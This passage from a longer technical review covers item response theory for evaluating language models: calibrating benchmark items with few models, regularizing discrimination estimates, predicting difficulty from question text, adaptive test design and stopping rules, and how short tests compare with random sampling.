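A response model that describes the calibration data well may still predict badly, so researchers usually test it by hiding some answers and predicting them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, using 22 datasets from HELM with 172 language models and 217,268 questions. They first removed duplicate questions, questions on which every model got the same result, and questions that fewer than 30 models had answered. Not every model had taken every test, so many cells of the response matrix were empty, and the likelihood skips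 those cells. They then hid 20 percent of the remaining answers and fitted a Rasch model with one ability per language model across all 22 datasets.

The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Rasch model reached 0.85 on the answers used to fit it and 0.83 on those held back. Giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset raised these to 0.89 and 0.87.

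That is a good fit, but it reflects differences between questions more than differences between models. Truong and colleagues got much of the same accuracy by predicting answers from each question's average pass rate, ignoring which model was answering. The AUC can therefore be high even when the ability estimates are poor.

For the same reason, one of their comparisons is less impressive than it looks. They scored a model on 50 random questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The Rasch score had an average AUC of 0.78, and the plain average had 0.50. But a plain average predicts the same chance of success for every question, so its AUC for a single model is always 0.50. The comparison shows that knowing the difficulty of the new questions helps predict the answers, but not that the Rasch model gives a better estimate of ability from 50 random questions.

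The studies disagree on how many parameters each item should have. Truong and colleagues found that the 2PL and 3PL predicted no better than the Rasch model, and suspected that they had too few AI models to estimate the extra parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each one. Adding a guessing parameter improved one common measure of fit on only one benchmark, and models with more parameters than the 2PL never scored best on a stricter measure.

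Bulut's data suggest that both conclusions can be right. On SWE-bench Verified, the 2PL fitted clearly better than the Rasch model, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, yet the ability estimates from the two models correlated at 0.995. Allowing discrimination to vary between items therefore made little difference to the ranking of complete runs. Discrimination matters more when choosing a few items for a short test, because an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination.

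### Items that look too good

Discrimination is also the easiest parameter to misestimate. If, for example, four models have abilities of −1, 0, 0.8 and 1.8, the two weaker ones might fail an item that the two stronger ones pass. With the item's difficulty set at 0.4, halfway between the two groups, the 2PL gives these four results a probability of 23 percent when discrimination is 1, 77 percent when it is 5 and 99.9 percent when it is 20. A steeper curve always fits better because every model above the item's difficulty passes and every model below it fails. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore infinite, and the software reports whatever large number it had reached when it stopped.

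Perfect separation of these four models proves little about an item, because an ordinary item with a true discrimination of 1 would produce it 23 percent of the time. In a bank of 1,000 such items, about 230 would separate the models perfectly by chance. With ten models at each of the four abilities, the probability for each item would fall below one in a million.

Items whose discrimination is overestimated by chance do disproportionate harm, because anyone who keeps only the most discriminating items in a bank will tend to select them, and so will an adaptive test that looks for the most informative item. Items that hardly separate the models cause the opposite problem. Takayama and Shimizu note that software often calculates difficulty by dividing one fitted value by another that is proportional to discrimination. When discrimination is close to zero, the result can be almost anything,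 and a single such item can dominate the average difficulty of a subject.

### Few models, many items

Psychometricians developed these methods for examinations in which thousands of people answer perhaps a few dozen items. AI benchmarks have more questions than models. Truong and colleagues had more than 1,000 questions for every model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *EVOUNA*, a set of human judgments on the answers of question-answering systems, is an extreme case, with 5,162 items and five test-takers.

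Adding items improves estimates of ability, because each item gives more information about every model that takes it. It does little to improve estimates of the item parameters, because each new item has its own unknown parameters. In simulations with 25 to 1,000 test-takers, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in the item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test-takers, at least from 100 upwards. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models.

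The table gives approximate errors for the Rasch model. It assumes that the abilities are known and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so real errors will be somewhat larger.

| Number of models | Standard error of difficulty, item at b = 0 | Standard error of difficulty, item at b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
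| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Hard items have nearly twice the error because so few models solve them. With 30 models, we would expect only about two to solve the item at b = 3, and one more or one fewer would change its estimated difficulty a lot. Hard items are also the ones evaluators most need for testing the strongest models.

Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model repeatedly can reduce the noise in its answers but does not add an independent test-taker. Less obviously, related models are not fully independent either. The MMLU data they used has 6,544 model entries, far more than most AI calibrations use, but many are variants of the same few base models. The usual standard errors are calculated as if all the entries were independent.

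Recording models' answer probabilities can partly substitute for adding more models. In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with recorded probabilities reduced item error slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. When they instead started with 100 models that had probabilities and added some with right-or-wrong answers, item error at first increased, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong answers the same weight as the probabilities. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level for the simulation rather than measuring it.

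In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive test of the approach. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and used them to generate artificial response matrices under three common response models. They then tried to recover the original values with four estimators: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and the pseudo-Siamese network. Because they knew the true values, they could measure the errors directly. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they recorded whether each estimator ran to completion and how well it recovered model rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics.

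The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could handle the size, but they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Both problems matter in AI evaluation, which usually combines a large benchmark with a small, uneven group of models. Abilities on a leaderboard may be skewed or form separate clusters, such as many small open models and a few much stronger ones. An estimator that assumes a single normal distribution may distort the item parameters when it is fitted to abilities like these.

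The warning about rankings is more serious. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues mean that evaluators can't assume errors in thousands of items will average out, even if they only want to rank complete runs. Such errors do seem to have averaged out in Bulut's comparison of the Rasch model and the 2PL.

Bulut reports that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well in this study. The study also recommends that evaluators check their own case by simulation. An evaluator fits the response model, treats the fitted parameters as true, generates artificial answers from the same number of AI models, and fits the response model again to those answers. If the second set of parameters is far from the first, the real calibration is probably no more accurate.

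Bulut followed this advice with simulated leaderboards of 27 or 54 runs and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is consistent with the warning about 30 test-takers, because the true difficulties were widely spread, with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. With that spread, a correlation of 0.96 leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits, which agrees with the table above. The estimates are accurate enough to tell easy tasks from hard ones, but not to rank tasks of similar difficulty. The response model also had no discriminations to estimate and was the correct one for the data.

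No single number of models makes a calibration reliable. A few dozen can sort items roughly by difficulty, but even around a hundred can give badly inflated discrimination estimates, as happened with the safety benchmarks.

### Holding the parameters back

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how reliable their discrimination estimates were and found that the highest ones were due mostly to chance. They randomly split their models into two halves and fitted the 2PL separately to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their discrimination in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination, averaged over ten random splits. On HarmBench, a similar set, they kept 38 percent.

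They used regularization, which discourages extreme values unless the data strongly support them. They put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept, the value that sets its difficulty once the discrimination is known. In the example with four models, the data alone give an infinite estimate of discrimination. With a prior in which the logarithm of discrimination has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate is about 1. Four answers are too few to outweigh this prior, but hundreds could.

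With the priors in place, the top 25 items kept 68 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that most of the parameters hardly changed.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination retained without priors | 28% | 38% |
| Discrimination retained with priors | 68% | 76% |

This is a large improvement for a small change in the software settings, and there seems to be little reason not to make it. Part of the increase is automatic, because a prior pulls the highest estimates down and they then drop less in the second half. A prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would give 100 percent retention, but the choice of the top 25 would then be arbitrary. The figures therefore show that the priors remove much of the exaggeration, but not that the 25 items chosen with priors are better than those chosen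 without them.

The split also makes the calibration look somewhat worse than it is, because each half had at most 96 models and the final fit used all of them. Even so, the top items lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination with the priors. A standard error calculated from their estimated discriminations will be too small.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Calibration takes a lot of computation because it requires running many models on every question. In the adaptive ranking system of Balkır and colleagues, the savings from adaptive testing offset this initial computation only after roughly 70 later model evaluations on the same dataset. Evaluators also have to calibrate any questions they add to replace leaked or outdated ones, since the new questions have no parameters.

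Truong and colleagues tried to avoid this by predicting a question's difficulty from its wording. They used Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to convert each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear formula turned those numbers into a difficulty. They fitted the formula inside the EM procedure, so the maximisation step adjusted one shared set of weights instead of a separate difficulty for each question. They call this amortized calibration. Once the weights are fitted, calibrating a new question requires one pass through the embedding model, and no test-taker has to answer it.

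Each dataset had its own predictor, and another covered all 22 together, with a short description of the dataset placed before each question. Across the datasets, predicted difficulties gave nearly the same AUC as ordinary calibration on both training and test data, and ability estimates of similar quality. Embeddings from Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer, led to the same conclusion.

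These results support using the predictor to score a model on many questions at once, where errors in individual difficulty estimates can cancel out. They give weaker support for adaptive testing, which picks questions one at a time and needs each estimate to be about right. Because the method uses the Rasch model, it predicts only difficulty and not discrimination, the parameter that causes the most trouble. The predictor also learns difficulty from past models' results, so it can't account for a kind of question becoming easy for a new generation of models.

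Truong and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B to generate questions. They gave it a target difficulty and rewarded it for writing questions whose predicted difficulty was close to the target. After training, the system wrote 64 candidates and kept the one closest to the target. The predicted difficulty missed the target by an average of 0.12 on the training set and 0.15 on the test set. But these errors were measured with the same kind of prediction that had guided the training, so they don't show that real models find the questions as hard as intended.

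A separate experiment used real answers from 35 models, graded by GPT-4. The researchers generated two banks of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and gave the models both these and the original questions. They used 27 models for calibration and eight as a test. For the eight test models, abilities measured on the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities measured on the originals. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.96 for the 27 calibration models, but that comparison was between the original questions and a pool that included them, which guaranteed some agreement. The researchers warn that generated questions may carry biases and need review by human experts.

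They tried the same shortcut for models, predicting each model's ability from the amount of computation used to train it, which they had for 67 models. The AUC was 0.82 on models and questions not used to fit the formula. This is only a weak test of the predicted abilities, because question difficulty accounts for so much of the AUC in these data.

### Where the answers come from

Reusing existing evaluations is a cheaper way to get test-takers. However, most published results can't be used for calibration because they give only a model's overall score, not its answer to each item.

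Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluations should normally be published with item-level data. They say an average score can't show whether the items separate strong models from weak ones, or whether a rise in scores reflects better models, saturation or leaked questions. Educational testers try new items on a sample of people and study the results before counting those items toward scores. AI developers rarely do the equivalent, and outsiders can't do it for them without the item-level answers.

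The main objection is that published test questions are more likely to end up in training data. Other researchers have proposed encrypting benchmarks or keeping them behind closed interfaces. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reply that secrecy would widen the gap between those who own the data and everyone else, and that open records help researchers detect leaks. The risk remains, but calibration requires less disclosure than their argument implies. A table showing which numbered items each model got right or wrong is enough to estimate difficulty and discrimination. Researchers need the wording only to find out why an item behaves oddly or to predict difficulty from text.

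The same group built OpenEval, an archive of item-level results that started with data from HELM and the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In April 2026 it had more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million responses. A later version of the paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, reports 10 million responses across 155,000 items, or about 65 per item. The number of models per dataset ranges from dozens to thousands. By the Rasch calculation above, 65 models would give a standard error of about 0.27 logits for the difficulty of an average item. Outside contributors have begun to add data, sometimes from few models. A recent addition listed by Open Eval Commons, which hosts the archive, has 2,074 items and only 25 models.

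Truong and colleagues have also released question difficulties for 22 HELM datasets, which other evaluators can use without doing any calibration. Their summary on Stanford's website links to them.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader collection that provides a shared format and public database for evaluation results. The team reports that it covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats, and estimates that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Calibration needs item-level records, which are optional in the database, so only some of these benchmarks can be calibrated from it. As a demonstration, the team fitted a response model to three of the datasets that had such records. The items of Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle test, were generally harder and more varied in difficulty than those of GPQA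 Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The same model can answer differently depending on the prompt, the settings and the software that runs it. A single laboratory can keep these constant in its own tests, but results pooled from many sources may mix them. LLaMA 65B, for example, had published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 percent because of differences in the evaluation software. A response model has no term for such differences. If all of one developer's results come from a favourable set-up, the calibration will treat the advantage as ability, and if a set-up affects only some items, it will distort their estimated difficulties.

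Evaluators could correct for set-up if the records described it, but the records usually don't. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23 percent of the records in Every Eval Ever include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 27 percent name the platform that ran the model.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official records, item by item. On one benchmark, the official record for Pythia contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and earned some points. On another, the two runs used different items under the same benchmark name because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. Either fault would put incorrect entries into a response matrix, and neither would be visible in an average score.

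## How does an adaptive test choose its questions and know when to stop?

Once an evaluator has a calibrated item bank, an adaptive test is a short loop. The computer starts with a guess about the new model's ability, usually the average of the models used for calibration, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the unused item that should tell most about a model of the estimated ability.
2. Give the model that item and mark the answer.
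3. Re-estimate ability from all the answers so far.
4. Compute the standard error of the estimate, and stop if it is small enough.

Adaptive testing is older than computers. Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test sorted its questions by the age at which about half of children could answer them. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes a child who starts at the nine-year level. The examiner moves down to the level where the child gets every question right, at seven and a half, and then up to the level where the child gets every question wrong, at ten. The child answers 60 of the 210 questions. Binet's examiner gave ten questions before each change of level, whereas a computer can adjust after every answer.

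### The loop by hand

The usual way to pick an item is by its Fisher information, the squared slope of the item's curve divided by the variance of the answer. In the 2PL this is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error is again 1/√ΣI, now summed over the items given so far.

Suppose a bank has eight items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
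| Difficulty b | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The starting guess for ability θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior adds a term to the 2PL estimating equation, which becomes Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ(θ)) = θ. The solution of this equation is the most probable ability given the prior and the answers.

| Step | Item given | Its information when chosen | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error, answers only | Standard error, with prior |
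|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | Right | 0.49 | 1.42 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.78 | Right | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.52 | Wrong | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.24 | Right | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.20 | Wrong | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.15 | Right | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

At step 2, the computer picks item 6, even though its difficulty is half a logit above the estimate and item 5's matches the estimate almost exactly. Item 6 has twice the discrimination of item 5, so it provides about three times the information (0.78 against 0.25). If the model had failed the first item, its estimate would have been −0.49 and the computer would have picked item 2 next.

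After three answers, the bank has no highly discriminating items left near this ability, so each further answer adds little information. Without the prior, even using all eight items would only reduce the standard error to 0.63.

The last column includes the prior as one extra unit of information. Li and colleagues leave that unit out of ATLAS's stopping rule, which makes the rule slightly stricter.

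A model's raw accuracy on such a test is a poor measure of its ability, because the computer selects items that the model has about an even chance of solving. In one of Weiss's examples, the test-taker got 15 of the last 28 items right. This way of selecting items is also why, as Zhuang and colleagues point out, strong candidates often feel that the GRE gets harder as it goes on.

### How short can the test be?

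An item gives its maximum information, a²/4, when P is one half. A test therefore needs at least 4/(a²s²) items to reach a standard error of s, however it selects them. A standard error of 0.3 requires at least 45 items if a = 1 and 12 if a = 2. A standard error of 0.1 requires at least 400 and 100, respectively.

ATLAS reached a standard error of 0.1 on HellaSwag after an average of 41 items. By the same formula, this requires items with discriminations above 3, or higher still if models can guess. Either the bank has some items with extremely high discrimination, or estimation error accounts for part of these high values.

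Items lose information as they get further from the model's ability, and sharp items lose it fastest.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 logit | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 logits | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 logits | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

An item whose difficulty is two logits from the test-taker's ability gives 42 percent of its maximum information when a = 1, but only 7 percent when a = 2. Matching difficulty to ability therefore saves fewer items when discrimination is low. The next table compares the fewest items that could give a standard error of 0.3 with the number needed if the evaluator draws items at random. It assumes a large bank in which every item has the same discrimination and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

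| Model's ability | a = 1, perfectly matched | a = 1, random | a = 2, perfectly matched | a = 2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 54 | 12 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 | 96 | 12 | 59 |

Perfect matching saves only nine of 54 items for an average model and ordinary items, but 47 of 59 for a strong model and sharp items. Adaptation therefore helps most when models differ widely in ability and the bank has sharp items at every level. A real adaptive test saves slightly fewer items than perfect matching because it uses its first few to find the right level.

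*Improving measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory* (Weiss, 1982) reports that adaptive tests given to people needed half as many items as conventional tests to reach the same reliability. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a reading test that needed 75 items with adaptive selection and 125 with random selection. It also compares adaptive selection from all 4,985 items of AIR-Bench with adaptive selection from 1 percent of them, and concludes that both a varied item bank and a good selection rule matter.

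### Fixed length or fixed precision

The designer has to decide when the test ends. A fixed-length test costs about the same to run on every model, but some estimates are more precise than others. Another option is a fixed-precision test, which continues until the standard error falls below a target, so the number of items varies.

Test length can vary widely. In two adaptive test records that Weiss prints, one person would have reached a target standard error of 0.25 after nine items and the other after 28. The second person's test had a stricter target of 0.20 and a limit of 40 items, and it ended at the limit with a standard error of 0.22. Without a limit, a test can use up most of its bank on a model for which it has few suitable items.

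The standard error usually falls with each answer, but it can rise. In the second person's record, it rose from 0.61 to 1.00 over two wrong answers, because the ability estimate dropped from 2.09 to 0.36 and the hard items already given provided little information at that lower level. A minimum length keeps the test from stopping on an early estimate that is about to change. ATLAS gives between 30 and 500 items, with a target standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

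If the evaluator only needs to know whether a model is above some threshold, the test can stop once the whole error band lies on one side of it. One of Weiss's tests, with a threshold of 1.0, stopped after 25 items with an ability estimate of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.43. That estimate is imprecise, but it was enough to classify the test-taker as below the threshold. The band extended only one standard error on each side, which is a fairly weak standard of proof. A band of two standard errors would have required a longer test.

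An evaluation can stop early without using item response theory. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that needs no calibrated items and checks during an evaluation whether the results so far are sufficient. The method suits new benchmarks, and safety tests in which the evaluator wants to cover every topic.

Adaptive tests can also take longer to run, even when they use fewer items. An evaluator can send a model all the items of a fixed benchmark at once, but an adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next item. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, lists this delay among the drawbacks of adaptive selection. Choosing items in batches, much as Binet's examiner did, reduces the delay, but the test adapts less often.

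### Starting and updating

The starting point does not matter much because, as Weiss notes, an adaptive test recovers quickly from a bad start. ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of 0 and the item whose difficulty is closest to it, while *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, starts with a random item. An evaluator who has already tested an earlier version of the same model could start from that version's estimated ability and perhaps save a few items.

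The method used to update the ability estimate matters more. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate until the model has at least one right and one wrong answer, which can take several items. Bayesian updating avoids this problem, but the prior pulls every estimate towards the average. In the worked example, the prior lowered the final ability estimate by 0.45 from the maximum likelihood value of 1.47.

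The prior's pull toward the average weakens as information accumulates. When the standard error from the answers alone is 0.3, the prior moves the estimate about 8 percent of the way toward the average, and when it is 0.1, about 1 percent. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018), a review of methods used in examinations, describes a common compromise, which is to use Bayesian updating early in the test and maximum likelihood for the final score. That seems sensible for short tests of AI models too, especially because evaluators often care most about the strongest models, which lie far from the average.

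Picking the most informative item at the current estimate also has a weakness early in the test, when the estimate may be far from the truth. A highly discriminating item is then likely to be too easy or too hard. Alternatives include averaging an item's information over the range of abilities still plausible. *Computerized Adaptive Testing Using the Nearest-Neighbors Criterion* reports that Bayesian rules of this kind had smaller errors in short tests and were equivalent in long ones. *Effects of Practical Constraints on Item Selection Rules* found that the non-random rules it compared performed similarly in tests of more than ten items. For a test with a minimum of 30 items, picking the most informative item is probably good enough.

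### Limits on repetition and content

If an adaptive test chooses items only to maximise information, it relies heavily on a few of them. Han simulated 2,000 test-takers who each answered 20 items from a bank of 400. More than half of the bank was never used, while the items with the highest discriminations came up very often. In a public examination, candidates would soon memorise those items and pass them on.

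The simplest remedy is to choose at random from several of the best items. G. Gage Kingsbury and Anthony Zara proposed this in 1989, and ATLAS does it with the top five. It stops models of similar ability from all getting the same test, but it puts no firm limit on how often an item appears. In Han's simulation, it only slightly reduced how often the most-used item appeared.

The Sympson-Hetter method is stricter. Through repeated simulations, the designer sets each item's probability of being used once the selection rule has picked it. If an item isn't used, the computer moves on to the next best one. Another method, a-stratification, saves the most discriminating items for the end of the test, when the ability estimate is accurate enough to match their difficulty to it. The test must have a fixed length, because the choice of items depends on how much of the test is complete.

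These limits can make ability estimates less precise. Han found that one strict method greatly increased the standard error for test-takers more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, because the bank had few very easy or very hard items and the limits kept the computer from using them. The strongest AI models are also far above average, where few items are hard enough to suit them.

Whether AI evaluators need such limits depends on who can see the items. Using the items in a public benchmark less often does not protect them, because anyone can already read them. With a private bank, the company that runs the model receives every item the evaluator sends, and repeated tests of new versions could eventually reveal the most useful ones. Limits then make sense for much the same reason as in examinations. In the ATLAS experiments, item exposure stayed below 12 percent, and tests overlapped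 by 11 to 23 percent. Because items are chosen randomly, a second run on the same model will use different ones, so reproducing a result requires the list of items as well as the score.

Content quotas keep a test from drawing too heavily on one topic. Information measures only how much an item helps estimate the single ability in the response model, so a mathematics test could end up mostly algebra if the algebra items were the most informative. In another of Kingsbury and Zara's methods, the computer compares each topic's share of the items given so far with a target share, then takes the next item from the topic furthest below its target. Li and colleagues recommend balancing content in shortened benchmarks, although their published selection procedure for ATLAS has no quota. Quotas also limit how short a test can be, since a 40-item test can't cover all 57 MMLU subjects.

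Weiss describes a related rule for "enemy" items, which give away each other's answers or are nearly the same question in different words. Once a test-taker is given one of these items, the computer blocks the others. Without this rule, an adaptive test of an AI model might choose several questions about the same passage in a row, which would violate the assumption of local independence.

### A short fixed test from the same bank

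An evaluator with a calibrated bank could instead select the most informative items once and give them to every model. This captures part of the saving, because a fixed test can also use highly discriminating items, but only an adaptive test can match the difficulty to each model.

How much that matters depends on how far apart the models are. In Weiss's example, a 50-item fixed test with highly discriminating items of average difficulty had a standard error of about 0.12 for a test-taker of average ability and more than 0.50 for someone 1.8 standard deviations above average. Spreading out the difficulties would make the precision more even, but each test-taker would then get fewer items at the right level. An adaptive test avoids this trade-off if its item bank is good enough.

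If all the models have similar ability, a fixed test aimed at that level does almost as well as an adaptive one. Every model then answers the same items, so an evaluator can compare the models item by item and report plain accuracy alongside the ability estimate.

Psychometricians disagree about whether adaptive tests are better for pass-or-fail decisions. Han says a fixed test with its information concentrated at the pass mark can be more efficient than an adaptive one, while Weiss's 1982 review reports that adaptive tests were shorter and more accurate, even against well-designed fixed tests. They may be describing different advantages. Items at the pass mark are the best ones for a candidate close to it, so adaptive selection can't improve on them there. The adaptive tests could use fewer items by stopping early for candidates who were clearly above or below the mark. A designer could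 combine the two advantages by giving every model the same items in the same order and stopping as soon as the result is clear.

### Items that only look sharp

All these calculations treat the estimated discriminations as the true ones, but an adaptive test tends to pick items whose discrimination is overestimated. An item with a true discrimination of 1 and an estimate of 1.5 appears to give 2.25 times as much information as it really does.

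For example, suppose that a bank has 200 items at exactly the right difficulty, all with a true discrimination of 1, and that the discrimination estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 20 items with the highest estimates will have an average estimate of about 1.53. The standard error after 20 answers is 0.29 if calculated from those estimates, but 0.45 if calculated from the true discriminations. Choosing the items with the highest estimates gained nothing, because all 200 items are equally good.

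Frederic Lord pointed out this problem in 1980. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe it as a case of a general statistical problem. Choosing the best few from a large set of uncertain estimates tends to favor those that look better than they are because of error.

The size of the effect depends on how many test-takers were used to calibrate the bank. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated 20-item tests drawn from banks of 197 and 788 items. With 1,000 test-takers in the calibration, the stated information was about 12 to 24 percent too high across the middle and upper-middle abilities. With 500, it was about 30 percent too high, and close to 40 percent in the worst case. With 500 test-takers and the larger bank, more than 90 percent of the items chosen at some middle abilities had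 overestimated discriminations.

Overstating information by 30 percent makes the standard error only 12 percent too small, and overstating it by 40 percent makes it about 15 percent too small. The actual errors in the ability estimates hardly changed in the middle of the range, and the adaptive test still outperformed a random one of the same length. The main problem was that the stated precision was too high, which matters most for tests that stop at a target standard error, because they stop too soon.

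This problem is likely to be worse in AI calibrations, which often use far fewer than 500 models and have larger banks relative to the test. The simulated banks held at most about 40 items for each one given, while ATLAS chose its 41 HellaSwag items from 5,600. The AdvBench items that looked most discriminating kept only 28 percent of their discrimination in a second group of models. A test made of those items would have a calculated standard error between three and four times too small. With the priors that raised the 28 percent to 68 percent, the calculated standard error would be about two-thirds of the true one.

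The same problem may affect the ATLAS results, despite calibration on more than 3,000 models. If the standard error was 0.1, the average error should have been about 0.08. Estimates from the short tests differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag, though by only 0.064 on TruthfulQA. Possible causes include overestimated discriminations, benchmarks that measure more than one ability, and the different estimation methods Li and colleagues used for the short tests and the whole bank.

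In Olea and colleagues' simulations, choosing items by difficulty alone almost removed the bias but made the ability estimates less accurate, because it passed over items that really do distinguish well between ability levels. They prefer a method that chooses almost at random at first and gives information more weight as the test goes on. This reduced but did not remove the overstatement, and it did not make the ability estimates worse.

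Another remedy is to calibrate the bank twice, on separate groups of test-takers, and to use one set of parameters for choosing items and the other for estimating ability and its standard error. An error that overstates an item's discrimination in the first group is then unlikely to recur in the second. For AI models, this requires no extra testing because the evaluator can split the existing response matrix, but each half contains fewer models and gives noisier parameter estimates. Closely related models should go in the same half, or the two sets of errors will not be independent.

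A short fixed test built from the items with the highest estimated discriminations has the same bias, but the bias is easier to correct. The evaluator can give the test's few dozen items to a new group of models and re-estimate the items' discriminations. An adaptive test may draw on hundreds or thousands of items, so the evaluator would have to repeat most of the calibration.

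## How much testing does this save, compared with a random sample?

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to draw some of its items at random and count the right answers. If a model's accuracy on the full benchmark is p, the standard error from n random items is about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets 80 percent of the benchmark right, 100 random items give a standard error of 4 percentage points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 3.2 points.

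| Random items | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 25 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Halving the error of a random sample takes four times as many items. So if a test of n selected items has r times the error of n random items, matching it would take about n/r² random items. For example, a 100-item test with 20 percent less error than 100 random items is as accurate as about 156 random items. This rule is rough, and it has to be adjusted when the sample includes a large part of the benchmark, because the error then falls faster as items are added.

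Papers on short tests usually report savings relative to the full benchmark, but a random sample with the same error is a fairer baseline. Any short test looks efficient compared with the full benchmark. Drawing 100 random items from a benchmark of 5,000 also cuts the number of items by 98 percent, with no calibration or response model.

### Short fixed tests

The first widely used short tests built on item response theory were fixed, meaning that every model got the same items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) fitted a 2PL model with several abilities to the results of earlier AI models. It then clustered items with similar parameters, kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster, and weighted that item by the size of its cluster.

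They also changed how the short test is scored. From the answers to the chosen items they estimated the new model's abilities, and from those its chance of success on every item it had not seen. The estimated accuracy is the number of right answers plus the sum of those chances, divided by the number of items in the benchmark. This estimate is steady, but it is biased if the response model is wrong. A plain sample average has the opposite weakness, so Polo and colleagues blend the two and give the sample average a weight of

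λ = B² / (σ²/n + B²)

where B is the estimated bias of the response model and σ² is the variance of the answers. With a bias of 2 points and a variance of 0.24, the sample average gets 14 percent of the weight at 100 random items and 63 percent at 1,000.

Polo and colleagues' method used 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions to predict the full accuracy of recent models, with an average error of 1.9 points. For a model with 60 percent accuracy, using the share of correct answers on 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.9 points, and it would take roughly 400 random questions to match the method's error. Some of the gain came from the scoring rather than the choice of questions, since the blended estimate also matched or improved on the plain one for random samples. An adaptive version reduced the error further but took more than five minutes to run.

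*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used more data, from over 5,000 models. It shortens six benchmarks from 28,632 items in total to about 860. The short version reconstructed each benchmark's score with a typical error of 1.24 points, and the total score with a typical error of 0.58 points. For a model with 65 percent accuracy, a random sample of 860 items would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

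These two results set a high bar for adaptive testing, because both come from tests that give every model the same items.

### Following a model through training

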